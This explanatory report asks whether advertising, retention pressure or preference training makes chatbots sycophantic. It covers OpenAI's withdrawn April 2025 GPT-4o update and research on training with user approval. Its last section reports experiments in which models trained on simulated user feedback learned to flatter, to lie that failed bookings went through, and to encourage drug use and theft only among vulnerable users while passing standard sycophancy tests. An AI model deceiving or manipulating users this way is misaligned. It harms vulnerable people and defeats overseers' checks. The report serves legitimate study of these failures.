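# Sycophancy, Dependence and Engagement in AI Chatbots Funded by Subscriptions and by Advertising

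## The case against advertising and how chatbot companies earn money

AI chatbots are computer programs that answer messages in ordinary language. The best known are general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A smaller group, companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, is sold mainly for friendship, romance or role-play. Users, researchers and sometimes the makers have complained that chatbots flatter people, that some users rely on them for comfort to a worrying degree, and that some replies and features mainly keep people talking.

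Critics made much the same complaints about social media in the 2010s and usually blamed advertising. Their explanation, the business-model hypothesis, is that funding a service by advertising causes it to maximise attention and so harm users. Most chatbots, however, developed without ads. OpenAI began showing them in ChatGPT only in February 2026, more than three years after launch, and Anthropic says Claude will stay ad-free. If advertising is the main cause of these problems, chatbots without ads should have had much less of them.

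### Why advertising gets the blame

An ad-funded platform earns more the longer people stay. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that revenue depends on users viewing or clicking as many ads as possible, so the ranking algorithms have to supply whatever keeps them on the site. Campaigners at the Center for Humane Technology (2021) describe a race for attention that sets the companies' interests against those of their users. This race could harm users because what they spend the most time on may not be good for them. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues concluded from a field experiment and a survey experiment that toxic posts arouse curiosity, and that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and raising engagement.

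*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) sets out the argument most rigorously, in a short economic model. The platform decides how much harmful content to show, and users decide how long to stay. Harmful content lowers what people get out of the platform, but it can also lengthen their visits, as when they can't stop reading an infuriating quarrel. A platform funded by ads earns more when users stay longer, so it can profit from material that leaves them worse off. If it is funded by subscriptions instead, the fee it can charge depends on how much people value the service as a whole. Harmful content lowers that value, so in the model the platform no longer has a reason to show it.

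In their online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues find an exception when they add network effects, meaning that users value a platform more when other people are active on it. Harmful content that increases activity can then raise what everyone is willing to pay, so a subscription platform may show it too, provided that its user base is large and not very sensitive to price. This mostly doesn't apply to chatbots, because someone who asks Claude about a lease gains almost nothing from how long strangers spend talking to Claude. (Character.AI, where users share the characters they create, is a partial exception.) A chatbot that charges a fee and shows no ads therefore comes close to the case where a platform has no incentive to harm its users in the model.

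If subscription-funded chatbots also flatter users and make them dependent, some assumption must be wrong, most likely that people value a service less when it leaves them worse off. Someone who spends an hour reading angry posts may well know that it spoiled the evening, but a user whose weak business plan a chatbot has praised may not learn for months that the plan is weak, and may happily renew the subscription in the meantime.

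This test does not cover every argument against advertising. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) also finds that users are worse off under advertising than under subscription, but for a different reason. In its model, naive users treat targeted ads as better evidence than they are and buy too much, which raises the price for everyone. The model holds time on the platform fixed, so its result is not evidence about whether ads make a service addictive.

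There is also evidence in advertising's favour. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,810 American Facebook users installed a browser extension that hid most ads for one group. Hiding 82% of ads raised time on the site by only 6%, which suggests that most people hardly mind them. In the simulations that follow the experiment, an ad-funded Facebook leaves users better off than one with a fee. But the simulations hold the quality of content constant, while under the business-model hypothesis, advertising changes the content. The experiment is good evidence that ads are a small burden on users, but it provides little evidence about what a company does to sell more of them.

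Several writers have applied the hypothesis to chatbots. Raffaele Ciriello, a lecturer in business information systems, argues in the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertising creates a structural conflict of interest, because the material that best sustains attention is often misleading, emotionally charged or harmful. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) similarly argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to optimise for how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an obvious interest in the argument. The point about return visits also applies to Anthropic's own consumer business, since a company that sells subscriptions wants people to return too.

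### Flattery, dependence and engagement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what is accurate or good for them. Researchers often use narrower definitions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2026) stresses that a chatbot should agree when the user is right or is stating a genuine preference, and it measures "inappropriate agreement", where the situation called for correction or resistance. Agreement rates alone can therefore overstate the problem. Sycophancy also does not always push people further in the direction they were leaning. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a sycophantic chatbot made the average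 participant's behaviour less polarised.

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that distresses the user or displaces other relationships and activities. Fondness or daily use alone does not meet this definition. Engagement-seeking behaviour means replies or design features that prolong a conversation or bring the user back, whether or not that helps the user. Examples include a question at the end of an answer and a notification saying that a companion chatbot "misses" its user. Because the definition is based on effect, such behaviour does not prove that the user was harmed or that the company planned it. The definition also covers both longer conversations and return visits, for which subscription companies have different financial incentives.

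To make a chatbot, a developer first trains a base model to predict text from a very large body of writing, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last step, the model writes responses, one or more reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In preference training, the score comes from people or from a model of people's ratings. Raters choose between two answers to the same message, and a separate reward model learns to assign each answer a number r that predicts their choices. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Developers can add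 cruder signals, such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If raters tend to prefer answers that please them, those answers will tend to get higher scores.

### What one more message is worth

Chatbot companies earn money in four main ways, and most combine several of them.

Under a flat subscription, the user pays a fixed monthly fee. Each extra message brings in no more revenue but adds to the company's serving cost, the money it spends on computing to answer. The company benefits when retention (the share of users who come back or keep paying after a given time) is high and churn (the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period) is low.

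A freemium service offers a basic version for free to lead some users to a paid tier. Each extra message from a free user costs the company money and earns none directly, but it may make the user more likely to upgrade by strengthening a habit or bringing them to a usage limit.

For a chatbot funded by advertising, an extra message is another place to put an ad. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) model the message's immediate value as the expected ad revenue minus the serving cost. They also point out that a chatbot reply costs a substantial amount to serve, while a conventional search query costs comparatively little. Longer use is therefore less certain to increase profit for an ad-funded chatbot than for older ad-funded services.

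Businesses pay either by the seat, which works much like a subscription, or by the volume of text the model processes. Volume pricing makes every extra message profitable, even without advertising, as long as the price exceeds the serving cost. But the customer sees the bill and has reason to keep it down, and the person using the chatbot is often someone else.

An example with invented figures shows why a subscription rewards a company for keeping subscribers rather than for increasing the time they spend chatting. A subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages, each of which costs the company 1 cent to answer, leaving $17 a month. If 5% of subscribers cancel every month, the average subscriber stays 1 / 0.05 = 20 months and brings in $340. If monthly cancellations fall to 4%, the average stay rises to 25 months and the total to $425. The company gains $85 per subscriber from that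 one-point drop, while a hundred extra messages a month would reduce its margin by $1 a month.

Subscription companies can still profit indirectly from the time people spend chatting, if heavy users are less likely to cancel. Suppose a more flattering chatbot cut monthly churn from 5% to 4% but also made people talk more. A subscriber could send up to 640 messages a month, more than double the original number, before the extra serving cost cancelled out the gain (a margin of $13.60 over 25 months is again $340). The threshold is even lower for free users. If a subscriber is worth $340, a free user's 1-cent message covers its cost if it raises the chance of an upgrade by one in 34,000.

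If the company instead charges no fee and puts an ad on one message in ten, an ad that sells for 6 cents brings in 0.6 cents a message. Each message costs 1 cent to serve, so the company loses money on every additional one. At 20 cents an ad, it brings in 2 cents a message and profits from extra use. The break-even price is 10 cents. On these figures, an ad-funded chatbot company has a strong financial reason to prolong conversations when ads are expensive, but less reason than the business-model hypothesis implies when they are cheap.

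OpenAI's stated aims are consistent with how subscriptions make money. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company did not measure success by time spent, and that less time in the product was often a sign it had worked. It also said that the company tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, and that users whom ChatGPT really helped would subscribe for the long term. However, data on return visits does not show whether a person came back for a good answer or for a kind word.

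Before 2026, ChatGPT had no ads, but it offered a free tier alongside paid subscriptions, which makes it an imperfect test of the hypothesis. In January 2026, shortly before the ads began, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) listed a free tier, an $8 tier called Go, and the more expensive Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscriptions. Like a young social network, OpenAI paid to serve its free users and hoped to earn money from them later, possibly through ads. Platform Papers' *Advertising is an emergent property* argues that successful platforms tend to reject advertising at first, out of concern for users or reputation, and adopt it once they mature. A defender of the hypothesis could then say that OpenAI was already building an audience for advertisers in 2023 or 2024. That reply needs evidence that the prospect of ads influenced particular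 decisions, because otherwise the hypothesis could be used to explain any misconduct by any popular free product.

If a chatbot without ads causes harm, then advertising is not necessary for that harm. Advertising might still make the harm worse, but researchers can only find out by studying chatbots that carry ads.

### Three rival explanations

The first explanation, the business-model hypothesis, is that advertising causes sycophancy, dependence and engagement-seeking. It predicts low levels of all three in ChatGPT before 2026, in Claude and in the paid companion apps, and higher levels in Meta AI, because Meta gets over 97% of its revenue from ads. It also predicts that ChatGPT got worse after February 2026, especially on the free and Go tiers, because OpenAI said it would keep ads off the others. However, a change to a model that serves every tier would also affect users on the other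 tiers. Longer conversations would be the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because they bring in more revenue from ads but not from a flat fee.

On a second view, the cause is pressure to grow and retain users, whatever the revenue model. Companies need users to come back, whether to renew a subscription, upgrade, see ads or impress investors, and they will keep whatever brings people back unless it visibly drives others away. Competition may not help. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models social media platforms whose users do not fully account for the harm engaging content does them, and finds that when users leave a dominant platform for a rival, the platforms may respond by showing more harmful content.

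If this is right, the behaviours should appear in ad-free consumer products and be most common at the moments that decide retention: the end of a conversation, a few days of absence, an attempt to cancel. Particular product decisions should trace back to internal targets for daily or weekly active users (people who use a product at least once in a day or a week). Companies that earn mostly from businesses should show less of this behaviour. Introducing ads should change little, at least while ad prices stay near the serving cost.

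Preference training is the third candidate. Here the training method produces flattery whatever the revenue model, because people reward answers that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens. In their idealised version, training multiplies the base model's probability of giving an answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β the strength of the training, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Sycophancy increases under light training if answers that agree with a false belief earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Take a base model that endorses a user's mistake 30% of the time, and give every endorsement a reward one point above every correction. With β = 1 the rate rises to about 54%. If the base model had endorsed the mistake only 1% of the time, the same training would bring it to less than 3%, so the effect is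 strongest where the model was unsure to begin with. (These percentages are invented.)

Two recent studies complicate this explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections of human preferences, subtracting the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and −2.3 points in a collection from annotators in five countries. The bias depends heavily on a company's choices about whom to ask and how.

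In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Base models, which have had no preference training, already shifted their answers towards a claim placed in the prompt. They mostly did not give way when the user objected, but every later version did, including those fine-tuned only on example answers. At least part of what people call sycophancy therefore does not require preference training. The models were small by commercial standards and the questions were multiple choice, so the study leaves open whether the same is true of flattery in long personal conversations.

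The training explanation predicts that sycophancy should vary with how a model is trained, not with how its company earns money. Sycophancy should appear even in freely available models that nobody pays for. It could also increase sharply between versions of a product while prices and customers stay the same, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The explanation applies much less to notifications, usage limits or cancellation screens, which product teams design and reward models don't score.

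Users discussing ChatGPT have reached similar theories on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some called flattery a by-product of training, while many thought it was a deliberate decision to raise engagement and retention. Both explanations can be true of the same product. A company under pressure to keep its users may add their approval to the reward signals used in training, or may approve a new model because it did well in an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares their behaviour. The flattery then comes from training that was shaped by the wish to retain users, and researchers cannot separate the two influences by measuring the finished model. To do so, they need evidence of why the company chose those signals, or a case in which training changed while the commercial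 pressure did not.

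## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, when ChatGPT still had no ads, an update made it so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The episode is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two explanations of what went wrong and reporters later interviewed dozens of its staff.

### From rollout to rollback

GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI began rolling out a new version on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality" (Neowin, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave only a little more detail, listing changes to when the model saves memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made its replies more proactive.

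Over the weekend, users posted many screenshots on X and Reddit, and VentureBeat (2025) collected several. One showed a message whose speaker said he had stopped taking medication and left his family because they were sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled English, and ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145, higher than at least 98% of people. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted its reply to a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" as a gag gift: "It's not just smart — it's genius."

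Some of these users were trying to elicit such replies, and screenshots cannot show how common the replies were. But OpenAI confirmed the pattern and said that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

On Sunday 27 April Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. According to Willison's published comparison of the leaked texts, OpenAI replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, at first blamed the old prompt. The company later said that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause,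 and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The cause was therefore probably how OpenAI had trained the new version.

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that by Tuesday afternoon Altman had said the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

### What OpenAI changed in training

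In the fuller of its two post-mortems, published on 2 May, OpenAI explains how it updates a model. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small adjustments to the training separately and then combine them into one model. The reward signals used in reinforcement learning cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

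The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say what the primary signal was, how much weight it lost, or how more recent data could have made the model more flattering. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

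A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the combined reward signals score a candid reply one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The candid reply still leads by 0.6 points after any one change and by 0.2 after any two. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, so training makes flattery more likely. Engineers who tested each change separately would not have seen the reversal.

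Thumbs data also has weaknesses. Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict how a user would rate a single answer, not which of two answers people would prefer. He suspected that this signal was too easy to over-optimise, meaning that the model found ways to score well without giving better answers. People usually press thumbs-down because something has gone wrong, but it is less clear who presses thumbs-up and why. Lambert also quoted John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought that sycophancy probably arises when the person who rates an answer also wrote the question. Users who press the thumbs buttons are always rating answers to their own questions. Someone who has just described a business plan wants to hear that it is good, while a paid rater has no stake in the plan.

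### Why the update passed OpenAI's tests

Before launch, the update went through offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. The results were generally good, but OpenAI admitted that none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec said the model should not be sycophantic and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested whether malicious users could do harm with the model, so they were unlikely to detect sycophancy toward ordinary users.

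Experienced staff also talked to the new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said that the model felt slightly off. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective doubts. It launched the update and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

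The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it partly measured what the new training had rewarded. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should get good thumbs ratings whether or not its answers have improved. The testers were the only people in the process who judged the model's manner by something other than whether users liked it.

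Users in the A/B test liked the model, while the public mocked it. The difference is understandable, because people in such a test see replies to their own messages, and praise for one's own idea can easily seem deserved. On social media, the same people could see ChatGPT praising a joke product just as warmly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter post-mortem of 29 April, gives a related explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

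Four former US government technologists suggest another cause in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). They note that OpenAI dissolved a team working on long-term safety in May 2024, and that two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported large cuts to the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts may have made the company more willing to launch. But OpenAI's testers noticed the problem, and the company overruled them. More time might have helped them find evidence to support their vague unease, but the launch went ahead mainly because of how OpenAI weighed the evidence it had.

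### The versions called HH and GG

The post-mortems mention "usage patterns" only in passing. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave these patterns a much larger role in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation published that November. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

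Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues had asked why it mattered. By April 2025, according to the Times, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, one of its members told the Times. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, according to three employees, but OpenAI still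 launched HH.

The Times account adds to OpenAI's version without contradicting it. The company had already admitted that it trusted the A/B results over its testers, and the Times added, citing four unnamed people, that those results included daily return rates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report how much more often users returned to HH, or how much this counted compared with users' preference for its answers. They do report that staff found after the launch that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which matches the post-mortems.

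The version that OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. The Times identifies it as GG, the update of late March. OpenAI described its behaviour as "more balanced", but Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered GG as well as HH. According to the Times, OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. When GG came out, Willison noted that it had just taken second place on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer.

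GG also makes it harder to attribute all the sycophancy to the new thumbs signal, because that signal cannot have made the March version sycophantic if OpenAI first used it in HH. A December 2025 Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, gives a possible explanation. People involved in the training said that OpenAI had long taught GPT-4o from its users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

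Unnamed staff who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena. Unnamed staff also said that engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some colleagues warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. These claims are consistent with a public note from August 2024, in which OpenAI announced a GPT-4o update that users "tend to prefer" and admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. User approval had probably been shaping GPT-4o for many months before HH, which would make the April update an extreme case of an existing practice.

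### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its two post-mortems, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, let users choose among personalities and invite more users to test new models. It said that problems with personality or reliability could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would make sycophancy tests part of the launch process and list known limitations when announcing even small updates.

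OpenAI has a mixed record on the promises that outsiders can check. Users can now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in less than a week, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. It listed known limitations for a voice update that month, but not in its notes on changes to ChatGPT's tone and style in January, February and March 2026. The company now announces small changes of style more openly than it did in April 2025. In March 2026 it said that it was reducing teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in ChatGPT's replies. Its review had evidently let these engagement-seeking phrases through, even though ChatGPT also carried ads by then.

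It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now tests every update for sycophancy and would hold one back over it. Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The later release notes contain no results from sycophancy tests. Even good results would leave some doubt, since an expert quoted by Goldman (2025) warned that a model may learn to avoid only obvious flattery.

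OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. The company had an internal "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, and in December Altman sent staff a memo calling for "better use of user signals" and for first place on rankings such as LM Arena. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Both of the company's statements may be true, but LM Arena ranks models by users' votes between two answers. Such a vote reflects what someone likes at that moment, and OpenAI had blamed the April failure on too much attention to short-term feedback.

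When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI kept it until February 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chose it every day, perhaps 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate (2026). These users may have valued its warmth more than its flattery, but their subscriptions gave OpenAI a reason to keep offering a model that it had itself criticised as too agreeable.

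### Training on approval and selecting for return visits

User reactions could have made ChatGPT more sycophantic in two ways. Approval data changed the model during training, and managers then compared finished versions and chose one that users preferred and came back to. OpenAI has publicly described the training effect in detail. It has also confirmed that A/B test results decided the launch, but only unnamed employees say that those results included higher daily return rates for HH.

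The first route supports the preference-training explanation, because sycophancy jumped when the training changed, while ChatGPT went on earning money in the same way. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, made a broader argument at the time of the update. VentureBeat quoted him as calling the behaviour "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls", and he saw it in Microsoft's Copilot too. "Inevitable" is too strong, since OpenAI says another reward signal had been keeping sycophancy down.

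The second route supports the view that pressure to retain users was to blame. The best evidence against that view is in Lambert's essay. He had talked to leading people who train model behaviour at several AI companies, and he wrote that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He thought OpenAI had simply made a mistake in training and testing the update. He also pointed out that heavier use raises OpenAI's costs, although the gain from keeping subscribers could still be larger. His sources, like those of the Times, are anonymous. Both accounts could also be right, because the people who trained the model may have been thinking only about better answers while the product team, which may have decided what to launch, was watching how many users came back.

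Selection can also make a model more sycophantic without anyone intending it. If five versions differ at random and managers choose the one with the best return rate, the winner's return rate will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, assuming a normal distribution. If flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with return rates (an invented figure), the winner will also be on average about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than the mean. That shift is modest for one update, but it can build up if engineers start each update from the last winner. However, managers can only choose among the versions that training has produced, so selection probably explains less of the sudden change in April than the new reward signal does.

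The episode gives little support to the business-model hypothesis. Neither OpenAI's post-mortems nor the Times investigation connects the choice of HH with any plan for ads, though OpenAI might already have been thinking of future advertisers. The quick withdrawal is also weak evidence that subscriptions protect users, because OpenAI acted after a public outcry, and its A/B test had suggested that ordinary users liked the update.

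How much each route contributed remains uncertain. OpenAI changed several things at once, and it has not published a comparison between HH and an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal.

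## Experiments that train models on user approval

Researchers outside OpenAI have trained smaller models on ratings of the models' answers, in experiments with no product to sell or subscribers to keep. If these models also become sycophantic, preference training can cause sycophancy without a revenue motive.

### How ratings change a model's answers

Reinforcement learning raises a model's expected reward, which is the average score of its answers weighted by how often it gives each one. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up a cold, and the model can either agree or explain that antibiotics don't work on viruses. If it agrees with probability p, its expected reward is p × r(agreement) + (1 − p) × r(correction), where r is the score of each reply. When agreement scores higher, the expected reward rises with p, so a model trained only to maximise it would end up agreeing every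 time. Developers usually limit this shift with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point.

The scores depend on the raters. Say that one-third of them check the facts and prefer the agreeing reply only 10% of the time, while the other two-thirds don't check and prefer it 85% of the time. Agreement then wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points, above the correction. If the model agreed 30% of the time at first, light training (β = 1 in the formula that Shapira and colleagues use) brings this to 39%. At β = 5 it reaches 76%, and at β = 10 it reaches 96%, although raters preferred the correction in four comparisons out of ten. With more careful raters, the same training would make the model more accurate. Once about 47% of them checked the facts, the correction would start to score higher. (All these figures are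 invented.)

Shapira and colleagues prove that when a model can give many different answers, the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreeing answers to correcting ones determines whether light training makes agreement more or less likely. A majority of raters preferring agreement is not enough to make it more likely. The proof assumes that the standard reward model can fit the raters' choices. Suppose raters favour agreement by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but favour the correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth. The average log-odds is then about −0.11, so training makes agreement slightly less likely, because the one strong preference for correction outweighs the nine weak preferences for agreement.

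Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where it had the higher average score and less common on the rest. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

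### Early work at Anthropic

The suspicion that human ratings cause sycophancy goes back to research at Anthropic, where the first results were mixed. In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested models with questions written by other language models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that sycophancy tended to increase with a model's size. But Yao and colleagues point out that large models in the study already agreed with users' stated opinions before any preference training, and that this training neither increased nor removed the tendency. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.

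In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, all trained on human feedback. They then took comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness ratings, labelled the answers for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and used a regression to estimate which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, its effect on any one choice was limited, and a reward model trained on such data also favoured truthful answers.

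Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three collections, including the same Anthropic one. Across the three, raters' preference for agreement was stronger when the user had shown little willingness to hear a different view. Raters may therefore teach a model to give way to the people who most need correcting.

Shapira and colleagues, like John Schulman, suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, since people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this conjecture.

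### Training on simulated users

A company that trains on its own customers' feedback creates this situation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study what could happen. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

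They used four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it.
- In booking conversations, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always failed, but the user could not see this.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
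- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their own views.

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except that it gave some poor advice and often agreed with users' political opinions. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the dangers of harmful choices and agreed with even extreme political opinions. One simulated therapy user was a pharmacist with a lottery addiction who was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Google's Gemma 2 models changed in similar ways. The largest has 27 billion parameters, about three times as many as the Llama model.

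In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when most users give sensible feedback and only some are "gameable", meaning that harmful replies can win their approval. They gave the model background notes that described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

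A simple calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouraging a harmful wish raises their ratings by 3 points and lowers everyone else's by 3. A model that encouraged everyone would lose 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 3 = 2.88 points on average. A model that could tell the two groups apart and encouraged only the vulnerable users would gain 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points on average, a tiny gain that the other users' ratings would not offset.

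In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the notes did not mention gullibility. The only difference in them was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, yet the model learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. When both groups started with identical messages, the model had to infer from the rest of the conversation which group a user belonged to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

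The researchers expected to prevent much of this, but their remedies worked poorly. Mixing in examples from standard safety datasets had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

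Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Many of the models scored about the same after training as before, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not change at all. The extra safety data improved some scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A company could therefore test its model for sycophancy before launch and still miss a problem that affects a small group of users.

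In one version, the researchers told the model to write out its reasoning before replying. A simulated restaurant owner, three days off methamphetamine, asked whether a small dose would help him get through the week. The model wrote that it aimed to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy" and planned to recommend the drug. Its training reward was based only on ratings, not return visits. The written reasoning is weak evidence that the model had such a goal, because the researchers had pressed it hard to explain its motives, and such reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.

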